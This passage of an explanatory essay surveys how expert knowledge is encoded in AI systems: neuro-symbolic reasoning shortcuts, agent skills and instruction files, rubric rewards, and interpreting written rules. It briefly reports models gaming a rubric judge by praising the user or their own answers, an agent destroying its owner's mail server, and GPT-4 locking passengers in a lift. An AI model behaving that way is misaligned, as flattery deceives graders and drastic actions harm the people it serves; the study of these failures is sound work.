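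Reading the images separately was no longer enough when the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. They also tested DeepProbLog on real dashcam pictures, where it had to choose among four driving actions based on 21 concepts. The table shows F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, with 100 being perfect.

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
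|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog, trained with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The concept scores for digits were far worse than guessing because the networks consistently gave each digit the wrong value. In the driving task, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the answer score by 3, so someone who compared only the answers would have chosen the system with the worse concepts.

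Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) collected tasks like these in a test suite called rsbench, described in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The suite includes a program that estimates, before anyone trains a network, how many shortcuts a task allows. The researchers found that learning good concepts is a "far-from-solved problem" for both ordinary neural networks and neuro-symbolic ones.

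Adding rules can remove shortcuts, but a network may still fail to learn the only remaining meaning. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) started with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With values limited to 0 to 4, three ways of assigning values to the digits fit these sums. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended one. They then added 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table shows the percentage of digits each system read correctly.

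| System | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With four sums, the top two systems scored what a network would get by reading every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly. That is a true reasoning shortcut, and it disappeared as the researchers added sums. Takemura and Inoue say the other systems also struggled to escape shortcuts, but those systems' scores don't fit that explanation. A score of 19.1 is about what a network would get by calling every image a 0, which contradicts most of the sums. DeepProbLog misread even the zeros, although the first sum determines their value. These systems seem to have failed to learn the task at all, so another rule from an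 expert might not have helped.

A network can also satisfy an "if" rule by never predicting that its condition is true. Takemura and Inoue removed the label from every 6 in the training data and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Semantic Loss never labelled an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it never broke the rule, but it didn't recognise a single 6, and neither did DeepProbLog or NeurASP. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92 per cent of the 6s.

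Agents that learn from rewards have the same problem. The survey describes one that must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The agent can swap the meanings of "pickaxe" and "gem" and still earn the full reward. This does no harm until someone gives the agent a new task that needs only the gem.

### What each remedy costs the expert

Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable fix, but it brings back the work that these systems were meant to avoid. In the driving task, someone has to answer 21 yes-or-no questions about every picture. In the worst case, the expert has to label every possible combination of concepts, because a flexible network may learn the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. The labels also have to be correct. Concept labels didn't fix left turns in the driving data, because many pictures had the relevant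 concepts wrongly marked as absent.

An expert can sometimes add a rule instead. The survey suggests telling the car's network that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will then break this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. The rule wouldn't catch the opposite mistake, since a network that labels red lights as pedestrians never reports red and green together. That mistake is safer, because at worst an ambulance would stop when it didn't have to. But the expert has to know about the ambiguity to think of the rule, and some rules can't be changed. For example, nobody can add an exception to arithmetic to help a network tell a 4 from a 5. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes building domain knowledge into the training objective as a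 preference, which is less strict than a rule.

Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can also work very well. In another digit experiment by Marconato and colleagues, the three systems had concept scores of about 0 when they learned only sums, and between 38 and 78 when they learned only products. When they learned both together, they scored between 98 and 99.8.

The expert has to choose the second task carefully. Sixty assignments fit 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If training also shows whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 are left. If it shows the product instead, 4 are left. (According to the survey, the product leaves only the intended assignment, but swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product.) Each extra task also needs its own set of correct answers.

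Prototypes need far fewer labels. The expert labels a few examples of each concept. The network still learns from the rules, but it assigns each new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested this in *Right for the Right Reasons*, using DeepProbLog on tasks from rsbench. With one labelled image per concept, the concept score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.96 for digits and from 0.25 to 0.94 for coloured shapes. For digits, first training the network in the ordinary way on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies raised the score only to 0.55.

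The method helped much less with driving. With 126 labelled pictures (2,646 yes-or-no labels), the score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. The set-up differed from Marconato and colleagues', so these scores aren't comparable with theirs. Prototypes work when examples of a concept resemble each other, and handwritten 4s look far more alike than pedestrians on a busy street. Omitting a concept from the labelled examples also lowered the score. On the coloured shapes, it fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

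If none of these remedies is practical, the system can at least warn the expert about concepts whose meaning is uncertain. The survey describes a method called BEARS, which trains five to ten networks to give correct answers while making their concept labels differ as much as possible. One network may label pedestrians as red lights and another may do the reverse, but all of them will label green lights the same way. Averaging their predictions therefore gives uncertain results only for the concepts that the rules and data don't determine. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a model should behave this way, spreading its confidence evenly over meanings that the data can't distinguish.

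An ordinary network usually can't express doubt about which of two labels is correct. Suppose it is shown a pedestrian and gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. If it treats them as independent, it also gives a 25 per cent chance that neither is true, which would mean the car should go. Training penalises this because the car should stop, so the network ends up certain of one label or the other, even though the data give no reason to prefer either.

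BEARS can show the expert which pictures to label first, though it doesn't correct any concepts itself. According to the survey, choosing pictures this way reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than relying on a single network's uncertainty. It mainly requires more computing time, since somebody has to train several networks instead of one. Agreement among the networks doesn't prove that a concept is right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut, so the expert still has to compare the concepts with some labelled pictures.

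## Written guidance for language-model agents

A language model has learned from text how people use words such as "pedestrian" and "red light", so an expert can use these words in written guidance without first labelling thousands of pictures. Much of the expert knowledge in today's agents is ordinary prose. Some of it becomes part of the model's input, and some shapes training and so changes the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network.

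| Form | What the expert writes | How it reaches the model | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Standing orders for a job or project | The software adds the whole text to every run | No |
| Skill file | A procedure for one type of task, sometimes with scripts and templates | The agent sees a short description and opens the rest if it seems relevant | No |
| Retrieved documents | Manuals, past decisions, reference material | The software searches a collection and adds the passages that seem relevant | No |
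| Rubric used as a test | Criteria for grading answers | It doesn't; a judge applies it to the answers | No |
| Rubric used as a reward | Criteria for grading answers | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely | Yes |

The head porter's two-page guide to handling samples would be an instruction file. A folder on packing frozen samples, with a script that works out how much dry ice to use, would be a skill. If the script is wrong, the porter can edit it and the next run will use the new version, but nobody can edit a model's weights in this way.

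*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections by the spring of 2026, up from 37,000 in January, though the same skill may appear in more than one collection.

### Meta's compliance agent

In September 2026, Meta described an agent that helps its specialists with one area of compliance. The same types of question came up in hundreds of product reviews, and an expert could spend days researching a single assessment.

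The agent works from more than 200 knowledge files. Some record the company's position on a question and the cases it applies to, some define terms, and some contain tests that a case must pass before the agent applies specialised knowledge to it. Separate files contain procedures, which Meta calls recipes. A recipe lists what to examine first, which knowledge files to open at each step and what a complete analysis includes, but contains no facts about the subject. An early version of the agent had a single instruction file and searched all the sources on every run. Changing to recipes cut the text the model processed per turn by about 80 per cent.

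Keeping facts apart from procedures makes mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a hospital laboratory built an agent like this, and the agent told a nurse to keep a blood sample for a potassium test in the fridge overnight. A biochemist objects that potassium leaks out of chilled blood cells and spoils the result. The system would check whether the agent could have reached the right answer from its files:

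- **Missing knowledge.** If no file mentions the leak, somebody has to add it.
- **Faulty procedure.** If a file does mention it, the recipe is at fault. It may never have directed the agent to check which test the sample was for.
- **Real ambiguity.** If the laboratory's biochemists disagree about the answer, the system leaves the question for them to discuss.

Meta first tried to classify corrections by their form, treating any new information from an expert as a sign of missing knowledge. This failed because an expert who corrects a conclusion may expose any of the three problems.

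After the diagnosis, the correction goes through these steps:

1. Several agents work out the smallest edit that would fix the cause, and check it against the other files.
2. Another agent looks for contradictions and damage to other positions. It sees only the edit and not the reason for it, so it can't share the first agents' assumptions. An ordinary program checks for broken references and oversized files.
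3. The system replays the case that went wrong. A judge model compares the new answer with the expert's correction, without knowing what changed.
4. The system runs regression tests, a stored set of questions that show whether the edit has broken anything else.
5. If the replay or a regression test fails, the system tries a different edit. If they succeed, a human expert reviews the edit and decides whether to approve it.
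6. The system adds the corrected case to the regression tests.

This is the coaching loop with most of the knowledge engineer's work automated. Unlike TEIRESIAS, it also tests each correction on other cases. One weakness is that the system attributes an error to the recipe whenever the files contain the right answer. Models sometimes fail to follow a sound procedure, and another edit may then lengthen the instructions without fixing anything.

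Meta reports that after six weeks of development, its experts rated the agent's work useful "almost all the time", that assessments took minutes instead of days, and that no correction had caused a regression. The post gives no percentage for the usefulness ratings, no count of assessments or corrections, and no measure of accuracy. As with ripple-down rules, the claim of no regressions applies only to the stored cases.

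### Charts at Siemens and fantasy football advice

In a Siemens study, Ulan uulu and colleagues interviewed an expert in the company's simulation software and an expert in chart design for 60 to 90 minutes each. They turned definite rules into Python functions, such as one that checks whether an optimisation has converged (settled on a stable result). They put design principles into the model's instructions. For example, a chart of an optimisation's history should show at most two quantities, with dashed lines for any that haven't converged.

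Twelve people scored charts from this agent and from a language model that could retrieve code examples but didn't have the experts' rules. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 0 to 3.

| Chart | With the experts' rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel plot, car battery | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Relation plot, car battery | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| History plot, car battery | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| History plot, electric motor | 3.00 | 0.42 |
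| Relation plot, suspension arm | 2.50 | 1.42 |
| Average | 2.60 | 0.85 |

The rules made a large difference. Without them, the model put 14 quantities on each history plot, with a scale so large that the lines looked flat. The evidence that non-experts got "expert-level" results is weaker, because the twelve evaluators didn't score any charts made by people. In separate comparisons, the agent's history plot was clearer than an engineer's, which used solid lines for everything, but the agent's relation plot was less insightful than an expert's.

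*Encoding Domain Expertise in Agents* (Butler, Wang and colleagues) describes an assistant that Amazon built for the National Football League. It advises people who play fantasy football, in which they pick imaginary teams of real players. When the developers asked analysts to define the league's statistics, the analysts instead described how they use them. For example, analysts use a player's share of the team's plays to judge how secure the player's role is, but not how many points the player might score. The developers put these descriptions into the agent.

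The analysts wrote 50 test questions, and after three rounds of feedback they rated over 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. They knew that an AI had written the answers, and the feedback may have fitted the agent to those questions. Guidance on what to check, and in what order, worked better than narrow rules, such as recommending any player with more than 15 targets (passes thrown to them) per game, which made the agent's advice worse in unusual cases.

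### Testing agents with and without guidance

Li and colleagues compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing company filings. They estimated that most tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The skills had to cover a whole class of problems without giving away the task's answer. A program checked the results. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The table shows six of these combinations.

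| Agent software and model | Tasks solved without skills | Tasks solved with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% |

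All 18 combinations improved. Skills helped most in natural science, where the success rate rose by 29 points. They helped least in software engineering (12 points) and mathematics (10 points), probably because models already know more about these two fields. But the average gain is probably higher than users would see in practice, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks if skills made no measurable difference.

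When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Some never opened the files they had written, and some followed advice that was stated confidently but wrong. The same three agents gained 18 to 25 points from the skills people had chosen.

Compact and standard-length skills raised the success rate by 19 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks. The largest drop was about four runs out of 54, which could be chance, but when the researchers read the records, they found that the skill had typically prescribed an elaborate procedure without indicating when a simpler method would do.

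Instruction files for programming have a weaker record. Developers often keep one, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, alongside their code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and a small Qwen model, on fixing bugs and adding features in real software projects.

| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Success rate, compared with no file | Cost, compared with no file |
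|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from well-known projects | The agent | −0.5% | +20% |
| 138 from less-known projects | The agent | −2% | +23% |
| The same 138 | The project's developers | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of these differences in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own. The agents generally followed the instructions. When a file mentioned the tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But project overviews didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

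The two studies' results may differ because of what each kind of file adds. A good skill contains a procedure the model doesn't know, whereas an overview describes code the agent can read for itself. Many instructions in such files also concern a team's conventions, and testing whether the code works doesn't show whether the agent followed them. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend the files for unusual requirements of this kind.

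Most tests of skills give the agent the right one for the task, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out. In ordinary use, an agent chooses from whatever skills its owner has installed, and it may also carry over notes from earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* proposes a way to test agents under these conditions but doesn't yet have results.

### When instructions multiply

People tend to add a line to an instruction file after each mistake and rarely remove one, according to research cited in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026). Unlike a correction in ripple-down rules, each new line applies to everything the agent does.

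How many instructions a model can follow depends on the kind of instruction. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68 per cent. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun in which GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, acknowledges that including a word is only one kind of instruction.

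Results were much worse when Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, counted only answers that followed every rule. The models had to write a short essay. Five rules always applied, including a word limit, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how many answers broke no rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
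|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Small error rates account for some of this decline. A model that follows each of 80 rules 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of them in only 45 per cent of its answers. At 95 per cent per rule, that falls to under 2 per cent. But performance also collapsed when Eliav counted only the five permanent rules, so the added rules must have made those harder to follow. For example, it is probably harder to keep to a word limit when the essay has to include dozens of particular words. Reformatting the rules, such as from plain text to a table, didn't reliably help.

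Even a few instructions can interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, kept to a limit on characters per line 99 per cent of the time when that was its only instruction, but 20 per cent of the time when it was given five others as well.

Models also follow a rule less often if it departs from the usual aim of a task. *ICLWorld* (2026) reports that in the puzzle game 2048, in which players merge numbered tiles, models did far better with a rule to maximise the score than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. This is a problem for experts, who have little reason to write down a rule the model would have followed anyway.

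### Corrections that turn into lists

A coach usually supplies corrections one at a time, and the agent has to work out what they have in common. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this.

In one task, an agent writes a program to count the flights on each department's expense claims, leaving out flights in "review queue B8". The agent first learns that Lufthansa is in B8, then learns from feedback during practice that Thai Airways is too and ITA Airways isn't. The hidden rule is that B8 consists of the founding members of Star Alliance, an airline partnership. The final test includes founding members that weren't in the feedback, such as United Airlines, along with similar airlines that aren't in B8.

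The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 80 such rules in 20 sequences of four, and earlier rules stay in force as new ones are added. The researchers checked that the main model, GPT-6-Luna, could identify the members of each group but couldn't infer the group from the first example. An agent that applied each rule only to its first example would score 50 per cent on average.

They tested six methods that agents use to learn from feedback without changing the model's weights. Each method ran once with feedback alone and once with a lesson from the task designers. In the lesson, the designers explained that each label stands for a well-known named group that includes the example and the confirmed member and excludes the rejected one. The designers also described how to apply the group to new cases, but didn't name any group. The table shows the average scores with GPT-6-Luna and the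 stronger GPT-6-Sol.

| Method | What the agent keeps | Luna | Luna with lesson | Sol | Sol with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 47.8% | – | 32.5% | – |
| Raw history | All earlier attempts and feedback | 52.3% | 63.5% | 70.3% | 83.8% |
| ACE | A playbook, edited item by item | 52.5% | 67.0% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Notes, rewritten each time | 52.8% | 68.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
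| GEPA | An improved set of instructions | 49.5% | 66.0% | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| Training-Free GRPO | Lessons from mixed results | 48.0% | 49.5% | 35.8% | 31.2% |
| EvoSkill | A library of skills | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 70.5% |
| ReasoningBank | General strategies | 33.5% | 30.0% | 24.8% | 20.8% |

With feedback alone, Luna mostly wrote lists of exceptions. Using ACE, it correctly left out the member revealed in practice 92.5 per cent of the time, but unseen members only 12.2 per cent. Its playbook listed Lufthansa and Thai Airways, with advice to go by the airline's exact name. With the lesson, the playbook recorded that B8 is Star Alliance, which was close but too broad, because the rule covered only the founding members.

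The lesson raised the scores of ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet and GEPA by 14.5 to 16.5 points with Luna. Most of the benefit came from the part explaining what the labels stand for. On its own, this part raised ACE's score by 19 points, while the advice on how to apply a group raised it by only 2.5. Luna's existing knowledge included which airlines belonged to Star Alliance, but not that the label "B8" referred to a group of that kind.

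A correct lesson could also do harm. With Luna, EvoSkill and ReasoningBank guessed at groups and removed all their members from the count, including many that should have stayed. Training-Free GRPO stored nothing, because it stores a lesson only when some attempts in a batch succeed and others fail, and no batch had mixed results. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 68.3 per cent when the heading described the lesson as verified and correct. When the same text had a neutral heading, it scored 53.8 per cent, because it often dropped the rule when it rewrote its notes.

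Sol worked out many of the groups without the lesson, and the lesson added only 3 points for ACE and 5.5 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Stronger models may therefore need less help in generalising from corrections. Luna's lists were reasonable, since two members and one non-member are compatible with many rules. With ACE, the lists were enough to pass 95 per cent of the practice levels. But when practice revealed another member missing from the list, the agent typically added that one and still missed the rest.

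A system like Meta's could approve the same kind of list. It replays the case the expert corrected, so an edit that only adds Thai Airways would pass. The expert reviewing the edit would have to notice that it was too narrow, or test it on an airline that hadn't come up.

### Rubrics as rewards

Experts can also write criteria for judging answers and leave the model to learn how to meet them. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test built this way, contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. The score is the total for those criteria, divided by the highest total possible.

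In an invented example, a user asks what to do about a neighbour who is breathing but won't wake up.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance at once | 10 | Yes |
| Explains how to keep checking the neighbour's breathing | 7 | No |
| Describes how to put the neighbour on their side | 5 | Yes |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −4 | Yes |

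The answer earns 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 points out of a possible 22, so it scores 0.5.

A score like this can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. After training, the model doesn't need the rubric in its input. But if a criterion turns out to be wrong, deleting it from the rubric won't undo what the model has learned.

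Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, guided by reference answers. On 1,000 *HealthBench* conversations, a small model trained with these rubrics scored up to 28 per cent higher (for example, 0.32 instead of 0.25) than one trained on a single overall mark from the judge. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a similar result from the AdvancedIF benchmark, for which experts wrote rubrics of up to 20 criteria for each conversation. Training with these rubrics as rewards raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

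AdvancedIF gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, a much harder test than partial credit. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three models earned 82 to 88 per cent of the available credit on business cases when each criterion counted separately, but a much smaller share of their answers met all the criteria. Partial credit lets a model learn from small improvements, but it also lets several minor points make up for a serious omission.

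A model can also meet the criteria without giving a better answer. In the example above, adding a sentence about breathing at the end of a long reply would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.82, even if a frightened neighbour would never read that far. Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that models in training learned to get higher scores from the judge by praising the user's question or their own answer, and then added criteria that penalised this.

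The judge can also be wrong. Kutomanov cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model marked 65.7 per cent of the answers as following all ten, but a program that checked them exactly marked only 21.3 per cent. A model trained on that judge's scores would often have earned rewards for instructions it hadn't followed.

Criteria that are easy to check may also displace the ones the expert cares about most. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found a similar imbalance in an agent that guided people through personal reflection, although its rules were in its instructions rather than a training rubric. The agent's behaviour changed in line with countable rules, such as length limits, but it didn't follow rules about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable. With a more strongly worded prompt, validating replies fell from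 84 to 52 per cent of turns, though the participants were also different. The agent's readiness to challenge participants didn't change. An expert could replace "don't be overly agreeable" with a countable rule, such as questioning at least one of the user's claims in each session, but an agent could satisfy that by questioning a trivial claim.

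## When an expert's words meet cases nobody foresaw

People write rules with certain cases in mind, and the agent will eventually meet others. Suppose the head porter has told the hospital robot to keep out of congested corridors, give way to people, and stay off the wards at rest time.

"Congested" is vague. One trolley doesn't make a corridor congested and ten do, but nobody has said how many it takes. The porter can fix this by choosing a number.

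The word "people" becomes unclear when the hospital buys a screen on wheels, through which a consultant at home talks to patients. The screen has a face and a voice and moves around, as a person does, but nobody gets hurt if the robot bumps into it. The porter never decided whether such a thing counts as a person, and to decide now, the porter has to think about what the rule is for.

The word "ward" could also fail because nothing in the robot's model corresponds to it, even though every patient knows where the ward is. Suppose the robot learns its own map from laser scans, and the map divides the building into zones by how fast the robot can travel. One zone covers half of a ward and the corridor outside it. A more precise definition of "ward" won't help unless somebody can translate it into the terms of the robot's model.

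### No vehicles in the park

In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann distinguished the problem with "people" from vagueness. A vague word such as "pink" has borderline cases in everyday use, and a more precise rule can settle them. But speakers can use a word for centuries without hesitation and still have no rule for some strange case. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The meaning of "cat" doesn't determine whether this is still a cat. He called this feature of words open texture, and thought no definition could remove it, because a definition covers only the possibilities its writer has thought of.

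H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are also unsettled. Until somebody turns up with an electric toy car, lawmakers haven't decided how much of the park's quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment. On this view, the porter didn't forget to mention the consultant's screen, because there was no answer to give until somebody made a choice.

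Lon Fuller objected that purpose matters in the supposedly clear cases too. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that a rule against vehicles should keep it out. If Fuller was right, an agent needs to know what a rule is for even when every word in it applies. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children didn't state its purpose.

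### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

A rule can also fail because of a condition that nobody wrote down. McCarthy named this the qualification problem, and described it in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but however long the list gets, someone can always think of another requirement. The instruction "Take the service lift to the laboratory" has the same problem, because the lift must be working and have room, there must be no fire alarm, and so on.

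McCarthy's remedy was to let the program assume that the boat is usable unless its facts imply that something prevents it. If the program later learns of a leak, it withdraws that conclusion. The expert therefore doesn't have to list every exception in advance. But the program still has to connect the new fact with the rule. If nothing in its knowledge links fire alarms to lifts, it can send the robot into the lift even after learning that the alarm is ringing.

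A language model has plenty of text about fire alarms and lifts in its training data, so it can supply many exceptions that no expert wrote down, but it can still miss obvious ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for somebody who wasn't its owner. The agent could have asked that person to change a password instead, and destroying the server left the owner unable to use the email too. The paper compares this to the frame problem, the difficulty in AI of representing everything an action changes and everything it leaves alone.

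### How language models interpret written principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift and was given Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift. It let them out after being told that some time had passed, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The first law doesn't rank the harm of infection against the harm of imprisonment.

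Such interpretations can affect training. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements determine what another model learns. Inconsistent judgements therefore make the training inconsistent.

He and colleagues measured the inconsistency with 56 rules adapted from the principles for Anthropic's Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of them. The measure is demanding because one dissenter is enough to count as disagreement. Five judges who each gave the minority answer at random 13 per cent of the time would also disagree in half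 of all cases.

Part of the disagreement came from how the models read the rules. Lawyers distinguish narrow readings, which keep to the text, from broad ones, which follow its purpose. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, but most read a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. The researchers then gave the model judges one of 12 instructions on interpretation, adapted from legal practice, and tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest without these instructions.

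The researchers also had a model rewrite rules until 12 interpreters (one model given 12 different instructions) agreed on them. The table shows three of the rules in shortened form. Disagreement is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule | Disagreement | Rewritten rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.03 |
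| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | 0.35 | Don't infringe them | 0.10 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.41 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.03 |

A strict reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody would say that it condones torture. The rewritten rule probably produces more agreement because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But an expert who wanted the agent to speak up against cruelty would have lost that requirement, and He and colleagues accept that consistent judgements may still not match what the rule's author intended.

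Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where principles conflict. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one, a user preparing to address a board of directors asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The models' answers differed widely in over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios.

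Models from different companies may differ because their makers want different things, so the researchers also checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's own published specification. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models. An answer passed if most judges found it compliant. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | All five answers passed | All five answers failed |
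|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Wide differences among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Wide differences among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers, at least one is likely to be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues argue that when all five fail, the specification is often at fault, for example because it tells the model both to assume good intentions and to avoid a possible harm.

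The judges also often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, compared with about half if they had flagged answers at random at similar rates. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the course outline because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, the judges disagreed about whether a simplified example of how banks assess loans amounts to financial advice. Neither the specification nor the ordinary meanings of "accuracy" and "advice" settled whether an omission can be inaccurate or an illustration can be advice.

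These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. People would also have to judge the same cases before we could tell whether language models are less consistent than they are. Human experts can disagree too, as eight meningitis specialists did about MYCIN's prescriptions.

### When the machine's model has no such thing

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that outgrows the terms of its own goal. Its ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. The argument goes as follows:

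1. A programmer defines the goal in terms of the agent's present ontology.
2. A powerful agent will be able to improve or replace that ontology.
3. The new ontology may not contain the states or objects that the goal mentions.
4. The agent then can't tell which outcomes count as success until the goal has a translation.

De Blanc's simplest example is an agent in a corridor that its model divides into four positions. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about movements and sensor readings. It matches each end with the same end in the old model, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle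 position counts as about half the old second and half the old third. The agent's goal stays the same, since only the right end has any value in the new model.

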